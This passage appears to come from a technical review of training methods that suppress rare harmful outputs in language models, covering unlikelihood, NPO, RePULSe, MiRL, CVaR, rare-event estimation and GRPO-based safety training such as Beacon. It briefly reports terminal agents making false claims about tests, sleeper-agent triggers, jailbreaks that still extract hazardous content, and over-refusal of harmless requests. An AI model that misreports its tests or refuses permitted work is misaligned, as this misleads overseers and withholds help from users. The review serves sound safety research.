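
The gate reversed the fall in the preferred answers' probability and almost stopped unrelated answers from losing probability. IPO, whose target margin limits how long it pushes, did nearly as well on the preferred answers.

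A rare answer can still be catastrophic, which makes this a drawback for safety. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent once in 10,000 replies, these methods may barely lower the probability of that answer because it is already low. They then rely on the preferred answer, here a refusal, to displace it. That will often work, but a developer would need to sample a great many replies to check.

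### Trials on safety behaviour

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that training on bad examples alone is enough. Its reasoning is that pre-training already gives a model a good estimate of which answers are plausible, so once training removes the wrong ones, the probability moves to the right ones. It cites a result in which penalising wrong answers alone matched standard reinforcement learning.

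The four-answer example shows that this argument holds only if the most likely remaining answer is a good one. It often is when a capable model works on a familiar problem, but if the model usually complies with harmful requests, the remaining answer is probably another way of complying. The paper also assumes that errors are easier to list than correct answers, but harmful instructions can take countless forms, while refusals are fairly uniform.

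Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, tested bad examples alongside good ones while fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a code-hacking task known to make models behave unethically in unrelated conversations. During training, a frozen copy of the model judged the answers. For each answer it classified as unethical, the method generated an ethical alternative and trained on the pair with DPO, giving the DPO loss a tenth of the weight of the coding loss.

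A larger model then scored answers to 24 harmless questions. The model trained with the DPO term averaged 91 out of 100, compared with 85 without it, and learned the hacking task equally well. The term therefore limited the spread of the misbehaviour without removing the narrow skill that caused it. Kolář's attempt to steer the model with supervised training alone, using no bad examples, failed, and he concludes that bad examples are critical.

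This evidence is too weak to support such a strong conclusion. Kolář reports the failed attempts in one sentence without figures, and his successful method used preferred answers as well as rejected ones. The scores are also hard to interpret, since the judge gave some answers 85 or 90 only because it disagreed with them. In Manacá's case, supervised refusals worked where DPO had failed. Both results can be right, because Kolář's supervised examples competed with continued training on hacked code and Manacá's did not.

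The method also can correct a fault only after the fault appears. It did not detect the hidden misbehaviour of a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only after a trigger. Once the trigger had activated the misbehaviour, the frozen copy detected it and training corrected it.

Bad examples help only if the loss penalises them. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) trained models on insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and found that the models learned to produce the code. Ordinary supervised training raises the probability of whatever text follows the warning.

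A developer can also teach a model what to avoid by training it on good examples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trained a model to disagree with statements describing undesirable traits. Training it instead to agree with statements describing desirable traits made it about as resistant to attacks but reduced its general ability more. Because the disagreement is the supervised target, this result does not show that lowering a bad answer's probability works better than raising a good one's.

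### Does the correction reach paraphrases?

A harmful answer can return in different words, or a user can reword the request. Pushing down one answer tends to make close rewordings of it less likely too. In the code-preference experiments, the rejected answers and their near variants lost more probability than any other answers. But a harmful answer in a different form can still gain probability, as the disclaimed instructions do in the four-answer example. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* also warns that a model may stop giving the exact target answer but still give equivalent ones.

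Adding supervised training on refusals helps, though not immediately. Welleck and colleagues show that when unlikelihood and supervised training have equal weight, the logits of answers labelled neither good nor bad rise as long as the bad answer has more than half the probability. If a model gives plain instructions 90 per cent of the time, disclaimed instructions 9 per cent and a refusal 1 per cent, one combined step of size 1 raises the refusal to 8 per cent but the disclaimed instructions to 51 per cent. The plain instructions fall to 41 per cent, which is below half, so further steps start to lower the logit of the disclaimed instructions too.

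The evidence on reworded requests comes mostly from unlearning and is mixed. *TULIP* (2026) found that NPO's forgetting dropped sharply on rephrased TOFU questions. It attributes the drop to NPO lowering the probability of answers to the original questions, whereas TULIP's method changes the internal states from which the model can recover the fact. *OFMU* (2025) reports forgetting scores for NPO of 0.41 on paraphrased questions, 0.34 on multi-step reasoning questions and 0.33 on questions in another language. If these are the usual p-values, all three would still pass the 0.05 threshold.

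The choice of training examples matters as well as the loss. *UPCORE* (2025) selects a core set of the data to be forgotten, and forgetting carried over from that set to paraphrases and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Li and colleagues' contradiction training, which used 110,000 varied examples, also worked on new sentence pairs, but its weaker results in full conversations suggest that the correction fades as the setting changes.

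Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than ordinary rewording. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge and found that jailbreaks could still make the model produce undesired content. Developers who use these losses should therefore test with requests and phrasings absent from the training data, and read what the model now writes in place of the penalised answer.

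## Rare bad outputs under reinforcement learning

Unlikelihood, gradient ascent and NPO train on bad answers that a developer supplies. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so as a fault becomes rarer, training has fewer examples of it. The fault can then level off at a rate too low for an ordinary test to detect but high enough to cause regular harm in a widely used product.

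### How often training meets a rare fault

A reinforcement-learning update lowers an answer's probability directly only if the model has sampled that answer. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that an unsampled answer can lose probability only indirectly, when other answers gain some or when the model generalises from similar answers. (This is a different team from the one behind DOOR.)

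One of their standard runs gives a concrete training budget. The model went through 20,000 prompts four times and wrote five answers to each prompt every time, which makes 400,000 answers. If a fault's rate stayed fixed, the expected numbers would be:

| Rate of the fault | Sightings in training | Chance of no sighting | Failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,000 | practically zero | 10,000,000 |
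| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | practically zero | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 67% | 1,000 |

In practice, training reduces the common fault, and the reduction slows itself down. In the two-answer model, the expected-reward weight p(1 − p)Δ is close to pΔ when p is small. A step that lowers z by a small amount lowers p in the same proportion, so p falls at a rate proportional to p². The solution is

1/p = 1/p₀ + ηΔt

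where p₀ is the starting probability, η the learning rate and t the number of steps. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes 9,900/(ηΔ) steps. Going from there to one in a million takes 990,000/(ηΔ), a hundred times as many. Gradient ascent on the bad answer would need the same number of steps for both stretches, because its weight stays near 1, but someone has to supply the bad answer.

GRPO strengthens the push from each sighting when it rescales the scores, but it cannot act on an answer that the model never sampled.

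### A second model that searches for bad answers

RePULSe, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, trains a second language model to write bad answers while the main model continues ordinary reinforcement learning. The second model aims at the distribution

σ(y) ∝ p(y) e^(−k r(y))

where p(y) is the main model's probability for answer y, r(y) is the reward and k sets how strongly low rewards count. Suppose k is 10 and a one-in-a-million answer scores 2 points below all the others. The exponential multiplies its relative probability by e²⁰, about 485 million, and it then makes up 99.8 per cent of σ. The factor p(y) keeps the search on bad answers that the main model might really give. Because σ depends on the current main model, the search also moves on as training suppresses particular answers.

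Sampling from σ exactly would mean scoring every possible answer, so RePULSe approximates it in four steps:

1. The second model writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program weights each answer by p(y)e^(−k r(y)) divided by the second model's own probability for it, then rescales the weights to add up to one.
3. The second model takes a gradient step towards σ. Its loss heavily penalises missing some kinds of bad answer, so that it does not settle on a single one.
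4. The main model writes its own answers and takes one step that combines ordinary reinforcement learning with gradient ascent on the weighted bad answers.

The reinforcement-learning term has to keep gradient ascent from damaging ordinary answers. Average performance fell when gradient ascent made up too large a share of the combined loss. The researchers preferred gradient ascent to unlikelihood because unlikelihood produces only a small gradient on tokens that are already improbable.

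They also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the second model's samples. Nearly all of these were bad, so the slightly less bad ones scored above average, and the main model quickly learned to produce them.

### Results for RePULSe

In the simplest test, the team trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a". A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an answer counted as bad if it contained any token from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words. Answers had at most two tokens, so the team could compute the probability of a bad answer exactly. They added the probability of a bad first token to the probability that each of the roughly 50,000 acceptable first tokens would appear and be followed by a bad one.

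PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning method, cut this total quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended with a much lower total. The average reward was nearly the same for all methods, as one would expect. If a bad answer lowers the reward by 10 points and occurs once in 10,000 samples, removing it raises the average by only 0.001.

This test had no KL penalty, and the main model ended up writing phrases such as "member member". The equal average reward therefore doesn't show that RePULSe leaves useful text intact. The team ran two larger trials with a KL penalty, on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary prompts:

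| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward below which an answer counted as bad | −5 | −7 |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test answers per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

In both trials, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between the rate of bad answers and the average reward after the KL penalty. For SmolLM, the advantage appeared where the rate of bad answers was lowest. Every method was allowed the same number of samples, and RePULSe used half of its samples on the second model, so its main model received half as many updates. A version that drew the bad answers from the main model itself did worse.

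RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with an automatic search for a string of tokens that breaks the safeguards, though that test used only ten prompts.

The faults in these trials were not extremely rare. The team also measured the average reward of the worst 0.01 per cent of SmolLM answers and the worst 0.3 per cent of Llama answers. It chose those shares to match the thresholds for a bad answer, which suggests that bad answers occurred at rates of around 1 in 10,000 for SmolLM and 3 in 1,000 for Llama. The ten SmolLM runs together produced only 500,000 test answers per setting, too few to measure a one-in-a-million fault.

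The strong KL penalties also helped RePULSe by letting training nearly converge on a small computing budget, so the main model lost little from getting half as many updates. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell far behind standard methods that had made twice as many passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to outperform them with enough training, but did not test this.

RePULSe could also be difficult to scale up because a well-trained model rarely gives bad answers, so the second model may get little signal to guide its search. The second model also looks only for answers that the reward model scores badly. The team set cautious thresholds after reading samples, but they acknowledge that some undesirable answers scored above them. If the reward model gives harmful instructions a good score, RePULSe won't suppress them. A developer who used RePULSe on a capable model would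 also have to keep the second model secure, since it is designed to produce harmful answers.

### Starting where the fault happens

A fault that is rare overall may be common in particular situations. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) use this in *MiRL* to train terminal agents, which complete tasks by running commands on a computer. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B on 2,017 tasks while a stronger model flagged and corrected its wrong steps. Of 12,746 wrong steps, 52.1 per cent fell into eight recurring types. The most common was making false claims about tests, such as saying that a check covers a case it does not.

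MiRL starts each group of training attempts just before a step where the agent misbehaved. It rebuilds the state of the computer by rerunning the earlier commands, and drops the case if any output differs from the original run. This left 219 of 640 starting points. An attempt earns a reward only if the final result passes the task's tests and a judge model finds that the agent avoided the original fault in its next five steps.

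To measure the effect, the team took 20 new starting points for each of four faults and sampled 16 continuations from each starting point. The comparison model, TMax-4B, was trained from the same Qwen model but rewarded only for passing the tests.

| Fault | Before training | After MiRL | TMax-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tests, judge used in training | 26.7% | 8.1% | 22.5% |
| False claims about tests, second judge | 29.8% | 11.7% | 28.4% |
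| Printing a binary file as text | 4.1% | about 5% | 21.9% |

The second judge found a similar drop in false claims, so the agent probably did not just learn to satisfy the first judge. Across the four faults, the average reduction was 43 to 57 per cent, depending on the judge. These rates apply only to situations where the original model had already committed the fault once, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

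Printing a binary file as text did not improve, probably because the fault was rare. At a rate of 4.1 per cent, about half of all groups of 16 attempts would not contain the fault, compared with under 1 per cent of groups for a fault at 26.7 per cent. Starting at the right point helps only if the model then repeats the fault often enough. The measurement was also coarse, because the fault appeared in only about 13 of 320 continuations.

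Tian and colleagues trained each version once, on a single base model, but each of MiRL's two changes seems to matter. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, starting at the faults added 7.9 points and the judge's verdict added another 6.5. Without that verdict, an agent gets full reward for an unchecked claim that happens to be right.

### Training on the worst outcomes

A developer can also change what reinforcement learning maximises. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so many good answers can make up for a terrible one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over only the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes using CVaR in RLHF to improve the average of the worst responses.

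In the two-answer model, CVaR has a simple gradient. If the fault is rarer than α, the weight is

p(1 − p)Δ/α

which is the ordinary weight multiplied by 1/α. With α = 0.01, a one-in-a-thousand fault gets a push 100 times as strong. If the fault is more common than α, however, all the outcomes that count are bad. A small improvement leaves their average unchanged, and the gradient is zero. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the general problem "blindness to success". Its remedy is to train on all outcomes at first and narrow the focus gradually.

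Giving the worst answers extra weight doesn't make them appear in samples more often. To collect 100 answers from the worst 1 in 10,000, a developer has to sample a million and discard 999,900. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* also deliberately samples riskier conditions, but this requires conditions that a developer can adjust. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) found no generally applicable way to reduce the waste. RePULSe tries to reduce it for language models by using a second model.

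Existing results for language models concern much more common failures. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. They used the whole batch at first, then gradually narrowed it to the answers with the lowest rewards. In the settings they compared for film reviews, they ended up keeping between 20 and 40 per cent of the batch.

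On the most negative film-review prompts, the average sentiment score rose from −1.16 with ordinary RLHF to −0.44. On the most toxic prompts from one set of comments, the score for avoiding toxicity rose from 1.69 to 2.06. The perplexity of positive reviews rose slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4.

The method selected the worst answers across different prompts, and a hostile opening tends to produce a hostile continuation. The experiments therefore show better behaviour on hard prompts, but not that CVaR can remove an answer that appears once in a million samples of the same prompt.

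### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Tests miss rare faults for the same reason that training does. If a developer samples n answers and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a one-in-a-million fault this way takes about three million answers with no failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common behaviours are under realistic prompts, also loses resolution for very rare events.

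Importance sampling needs far fewer answers. The developer samples from an altered model q that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of [p(y)/q(y) if y is a failure, otherwise 0]

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in a million samples and the altered model gives it once in ten. A hundred samples from the altered model would then contain the answer about ten times. Each occurrence counts as 0.00001, the original model's probability divided by the altered model's. Since a tenth of the samples contain the answer, the average over all samples is one in a million, which matches the original model's rate.

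In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal values that steers it away from refusing. They could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the rate. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated harmful-answer rate of 5 in a trillion for one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 1.5 in 1,000 for a paraphrase of that request.

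The main danger in estimating a failure rate from an altered model is that the altered model may miss some kinds of failure. If the original model is equally likely to give two harmful answers and the altered model almost never gives one of them, most estimates will be half the true rate, with no sign of the error. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights to make the event more likely, and limit how far the model drifts from the original. Their method needs a smooth score to guide the search towards the event, but no examples of it.

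They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. One family of events depended on particular tokens appearing in the text and had probabilities below one in ten million. For these, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training was counted. The estimates were still imprecise. With 128 samples from GPT-2 per estimate, 95 per cent of estimates for events this rare typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

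Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability of a fault. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding examples of the fault and training on them. They also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and estimating the fault's probability from the tail, which requires no examples. This method might eventually allow training against a fault that nobody has managed to sample, but it was less accurate than importance sampling, and they tested both only on single-token outputs from models with one to four layers.

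### Does generalisation take care of the rest?

One objection to this line of work is that training can make a bad answer less likely even if the model never sampled it. Suppressing one set of bomb-making instructions, for example, should make similar ones less likely too. This does happen. In preliminary tests on SmolLM, Zhao and colleagues found that penalising a wider set of low-scoring answers reduced the worst answers more than penalising only the worst-scoring ones. They suspect generalisation is the reason. MiRL's improvements also carried over to starting points absent from training.

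How much this helps a developer depends on how much the rare fault declines when the common one does. Suppose training cuts a common fault from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold fall (4.6 nats), and a related one-in-a-million fault falls by half as many nats, which is tenfold. The rare fault still occurs once in ten million queries, or 100 times in a billion. Generalisation also depends on sampling some bad answers during training. Once nearly every sampled answer is good, the updates contain little information about bad ones.

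The DistilGPT2 test supports this. The model's bad answers were mostly swear words, which resemble one another, so suppressing some should have helped suppress the rest, but standard reinforcement learning still stalled. However, the test used only one prompt and two tokens, which gave the model little variety to learn from.

Larger models still give some harmful answers after all their safety training. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely token, and the share that received at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

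| Model | Likeliest answer | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge model may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63 per cent of requests. The models were also trained in different ways, so the figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They show that generalisation had not reduced the rates to zero, but not how high the rates would have been without it.

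Generalisation can also worsen behaviour. TMax-4B's reward did not depend on whether the agent printed binary files as text, and that fault became about five times as common. The agent can pass the tests for many tasks despite this fault, so training may have reinforced it along with the rest of a successful attempt.

A direct test would be to omit one kind of harmful answer from training, penalise similar kinds, and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the omitted kind before and after training. Methods for making such estimates now exist, at least for small models.

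## Requests on which every sampled answer is harmful

Reinforcement learning has little direct effect on a fault that appears in every sampled answer, just as it has little on one too rare to appear in the samples. If a model gives eight answers to a request and all eight are harmful, none is clearly better than the rest, so training has nothing to reinforce. The training signal is therefore weak from the first step, whereas DPO's weakens only as training goes on.

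### Why the gradient vanishes

The bound that Razin and colleagues proved on a prompt's gradient takes this form when rewards lie between −1 and 1:

size of the expected gradient ≤ 6Lγσ^(2/3)

Here L is the answer length in tokens, γ the sensitivity of the logits to the parameters, and σ the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards.

In the proof, an answer is an outlier if its reward differs from the average by more than a chosen threshold c. The outliers have a combined probability of at most σ²/c² by Chebyshev's inequality. Replacing their rewards with the average therefore changes the gradient by at most 4Lγσ²/c².

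After this replacement, every reward lies within c of the average. The gradient on a token's logit is the token's probability times the difference between the average reward of answers that continue with that token and the average reward of all continuations from that point. This difference can't exceed 2c, so the remaining gradient is at most 2Lγc. Setting c to σ^(2/3) and adding the two parts gives the bound.

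The gradient can shrink much faster than the bound. Suppose a safe answer scores 1 and a harmful one −1. When the chance of a safe answer drops from one half to 1 in 1,000, the bound falls to 16 per cent of its earlier value. In the two-answer model, the gradient itself falls to 0.4 per cent of its earlier value, because it is proportional to the reward variance, σ².

Failing to sample a good answer may not be the only reason reinforcement learning fails on these prompts. Razin and colleagues tested this on classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. They first trained each model to spread its guesses over several random labels per example, then rewarded a single label. For some examples this label was not among the original ones, so nearly all the model's guesses earned the same low reward. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement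 learning could not reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

They also proved that, in a simple linear model, reinforcement learning takes time at least proportional to 1/σ² to get such an example right, while supervised training takes time at most proportional to log(1/σ). The table shows the size of this difference in the two-answer model by giving the time each loss takes to raise the probability of refusal to 50%. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the reward gap is 1.

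| Starting chance of refusal | SFT on the refusal | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14.8 | about 1,000,000 |

A more accurate reward model does not necessarily help. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to write. For example, a reward model could rank every refusal above every harmful answer but score the harmful answers almost equally. A language model that writes only harmful answers would then learn very slowly, while one that already refuses half the time could learn well from the same reward model.

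### A short supervised phase

Razin and colleagues found many prompts with low and nearly constant rewards in three of seven text-generation datasets. On one of these, a set of questions about passages of text called NarrativeQA, a small model reached an average training reward of 0.101 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.537 when a supervised phase came first.

They also tried learning rates up to 1,000 times higher, more random sampling, and an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many answers. None of these raised the training reward above 0.101. Like Adam's rescaling, a higher learning rate doesn't change how much each prompt contributes relative to the others.

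The supervised phase could be short. With 1 per cent of the labelled examples and 40 per cent of the usual steps, the model still reached 96 per cent of the reward it got after a full supervised phase. Supervised training only has to make good answers common enough to be sampled during reinforcement learning. These experiments did not involve safety, but the same reasoning applies to refusals.

### How often a group contains both kinds of answer

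Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculated how often GRPO gets a useful comparison on a harmful request. (This is a different team from the one that measured how often DPO corrects a ranking.) Suppose the scorer gives one score to safe answers and another to harmful ones. Let p now stand for the chance that a single answer is safe, and let G be the number of answers in a group. All G answers are safe with probability p^G and all are harmful with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

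1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance of a safe answer | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.992 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.570 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.474 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.062 |

This explains why a little supervised training can help a lot. Raising the chance of a safe answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 makes groups of eight answers about 70 times as likely to contain both safe and harmful ones, even though the model still gives a harmful answer nine times out of ten.

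GRPO gets no gradient from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, whether they are all refusals or all harmful. This is called advantage collapse. When Chen and colleagues ran plain GRPO on harmful prompts with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, all eight sampled answers were harmful in half of the groups.

The same thing happens in mathematics. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 28 to 45 per cent of groups had identical scores, which was not visible in the loss and accuracy curves. Over 245 training runs, the rate of such groups early in training explained 62 per cent of the variance in final accuracy. Their measure combines groups whose answers are all correct with groups whose answers are all wrong. A developer doing safety training should count the two separately, which requires only the raw scores.

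### Discarding, resampling and rescoring uniform groups

A common remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard uniform groups and sample more prompts until every group in the batch contains both safe and harmful answers. This saves computation, but it skips the requests on which the model always fails. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes drawing more answers to hard prompts instead, which works if safe answers are uncommon but not very rare. If 1 in 100 answers is safe, going from 8 answers to 64 raises the share of mixed groups from 8 to 47 per cent. If only 1 in 1,000 is safe, 94 per cent of groups are still uniform with 64 answers.

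Training can also keep the uniform groups but compare their answers with something outside the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a version that compares each score with a constant. A method by He et al. adds invented scores to the group before computing its average. In an all-wrong group, the invented scores are slightly higher than the real ones, so every real answer falls below the average and training makes it less likely. The method raised accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 6 percentage points.

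On a harmful request, this method would lower the probability of eight harmful answers without raising that of a safe one. The squeezing effect could then shift that probability to other harmful answers. Chen and colleagues did not test it, but they tried three other GRPO variants that address advantage collapse in other settings. None made Qwen3-8B safer than plain GRPO did.

A scorer that grades answers on a continuous scale avoids exact ties, but Chen and colleagues point out that it can reward the least harmful of eight harmful answers.

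### How an entropy bonus makes harmful answers more varied

Developers often add an entropy bonus to keep a model exploring. In an all-harmful group the reward contributes nothing, so only the bonus and the KL penalty still act on the model. Chen and colleagues work out where these two lead if every answer within the model's reach is harmful. The best distribution raises each answer's probability under the reference model to the power

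α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here λ_KL is the weight of the KL penalty and λ_H the weight of the entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues set both to 1, which makes α one half, so each probability becomes proportional to its square root. Four harmful answers with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would move to 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07. The model is exactly as harmful as before, but less predictable.

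In their runs, Chen and colleagues saw what they call unsafe diversification: the share of harmful answers to difficult prompts stayed high while those answers became more varied in meaning.

The result assumes that no safe answer is within reach. Suppose a single refusal has a probability of 0.001 and a single harmful answer has the rest. Taking square roots and rescaling raises the refusal to 3 per cent, so about a fifth of groups of eight would be mixed, and the bonus helps. But the bonus favours whichever kind of answer has more possible wordings. If 100 refusals share the 0.001 and a million harmful texts share the rest, the total chance of a refusal falls to about 0.0003. The second case is probably more realistic, because refusals vary less in wording than harmful answers do.

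Chen and colleagues report no run without the entropy bonus, so they have not shown that the bonus caused the growing variety. Their bonus was also strong. In Razin and colleagues' experiments on NarrativeQA, a bonus with the same weight cut the training reward from 0.101 to 0.011.

### Giving the model a safe answer to learn from

Chen and colleagues' remedy, called Beacon, makes four changes to GRPO:

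1. On harmful prompts, a supervised term raises the probability of a safe reference answer, including the reasoning that leads to it. It works even if all eight sampled answers are harmful.
2. A filter pairs the best answer in each group with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. It then drops the pair with the smallest difference.
3. On harmful prompts, the reward measures only safety. On harmless ones, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the scores for safety, usefulness and honesty, so a needless refusal earns less.
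4. An additional KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

The model may never refuse these requests unprompted, so ordinary sampling may not supply the reference answers. Beacon takes them from *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), in which the model wrote them itself after an added instruction told it that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. A safety classifier then removed unsafe answers, and the model trained on the rest without the added instruction.

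The instruction was essential. As a comparison, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt without it and kept a prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that gets a safe answer 10 per cent of the time passes this test once in 100,000 tries, so the surviving data came mostly from prompts that the model already handled well. Training on it left Qwen3-8B with a safety error of 21.3, slightly worse than the original 19.6. With the instruction, the error fell to 4.5. (Safety error is the average of three harmful-response rates and the rate of false refusals, in per cent.)

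On the smallest Qwen3 model, this supervised method also beat GRPO, with a safety error of 29.7 compared with 37.0. It took about 3 hours, including writing the data, while GRPO took 21.

### Results on four models

The first percentage in each cell of the next table is the average rate of harmful responses across three benchmarks, and the second is the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

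| Model | Before | Plain GRPO | SFT only (Lee and colleagues) | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 / 0.8 | 33.0 / 0.8 | 5.8 / 2.8 | 1.9 / 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 0.4 | 20.0 / 2.0 | 5.6 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 / 1.2 | 30.8 / 6.4 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 21.5 / 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 / 0.4 | 13.0 / 25.6 | 24.9 / 1.6 | 8.2 / 0.4 |

Beacon gave the lowest average rate of harmful responses on all four models. The choice of judge made little difference. On Qwen3-8B, human raters put the safety error at 1.9 for Beacon and 16.8 for plain GRPO, close to the automatic judge's 1.9 and 15.5.

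On the two DeepSeek models, plain GRPO reduced harmful responses more than supervised training alone. On one benchmark, HarmBench, it also beat Beacon on the 8B model, with 18.8 per cent harmful responses against 20.9. The DeepSeek models started out more harmful than the Qwen ones, but a model's average rate of harmful responses does not determine how many of its groups are mixed. A model that answers every request safely half the time has mixed answers in 99 per cent of its groups of eight. A model that always refuses half the requests and always complies with the rest has the same average but no mixed groups. The DeepSeek models may have been closer to the first case. Lee and colleagues also note that their supervised method relies on safety knowledge from earlier training, and the DeepSeek models may have had less of it.

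DeepSeek-8B improved after plain GRPO, but it also refused a quarter of harmless requests, and its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 67.7 to 63.3 per cent. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone. The reward soon reached its maximum, the answers became very short, and the model began refusing harmless requests. Mixing in harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness.

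On Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO made the model worse overall. Harmful responses fell somewhat on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but rose from 8.3 to 32.0 per cent on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues don't explain the rise, and Qwen3-8B improved on the same benchmark.

Plain GRPO might do better with other settings. Chen and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of 1, compared with 0.001 in Kim and colleagues' experiments. A heavy penalty keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, which is harmful on these prompts.

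### How much the supervised term contributed

Chen and colleagues removed parts of Beacon in turn on Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Safety error | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 15.52 | 2.0% |
| Filter only | 5.16 | 10.2% |
| Filter and supervised term | 2.36 | 14.4% |
| Everything except the supervised term | 4.68 | 1.6% |
| Everything except the filter | 5.42 | 1.4% |
| Full method | 1.88 | 1.2% |

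Removing the supervised term raises the error from 1.88 to 4.68. The term accounts for only 2.8 of the 13.6 points by which Beacon improves on plain GRPO, but it removes 60 per cent of the error that the other parts leave. Counting only harmful responses, the rate is about 5.7 per cent without the term and 2.1 per cent with it. Lee and colleagues' supervised training reached 5.6 per cent without any reinforcement learning, so the two approaches reach about the same rate separately and a much lower one together.

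Adding the filter to plain GRPO apparently cut the error by two thirds, which is harder to believe. The filter cannot help with an all-harmful group, and it drops the answers with the least influence on training. Chen and colleagues argue that these answers dilute the signal from the others, but this effect seems too weak to explain so large a change.

At least one figure in the table must also be wrong or be defined differently. A false-refusal rate of 14.4 per cent would alone add 3.6 points to the safety error, but the error in that row is only 2.36. The ablations are therefore only a rough guide to what each part contributed.

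Adding the supervised term to the filter raised false refusals from 10.2 to 14.4 per cent. The separate reward for harmless prompts and the additional KL penalty then reduced them to 1.2 per cent.

Supervised training followed by GRPO worked much less well in the same study, with a safety error of 12.49. Plain GRPO did worse, but Lee and colleagues' method achieved 4.50 on the same model. Chen and colleagues don't describe the supervised stage of this run. If it used the same refusals, GRPO must have undone much of what the model had learned.

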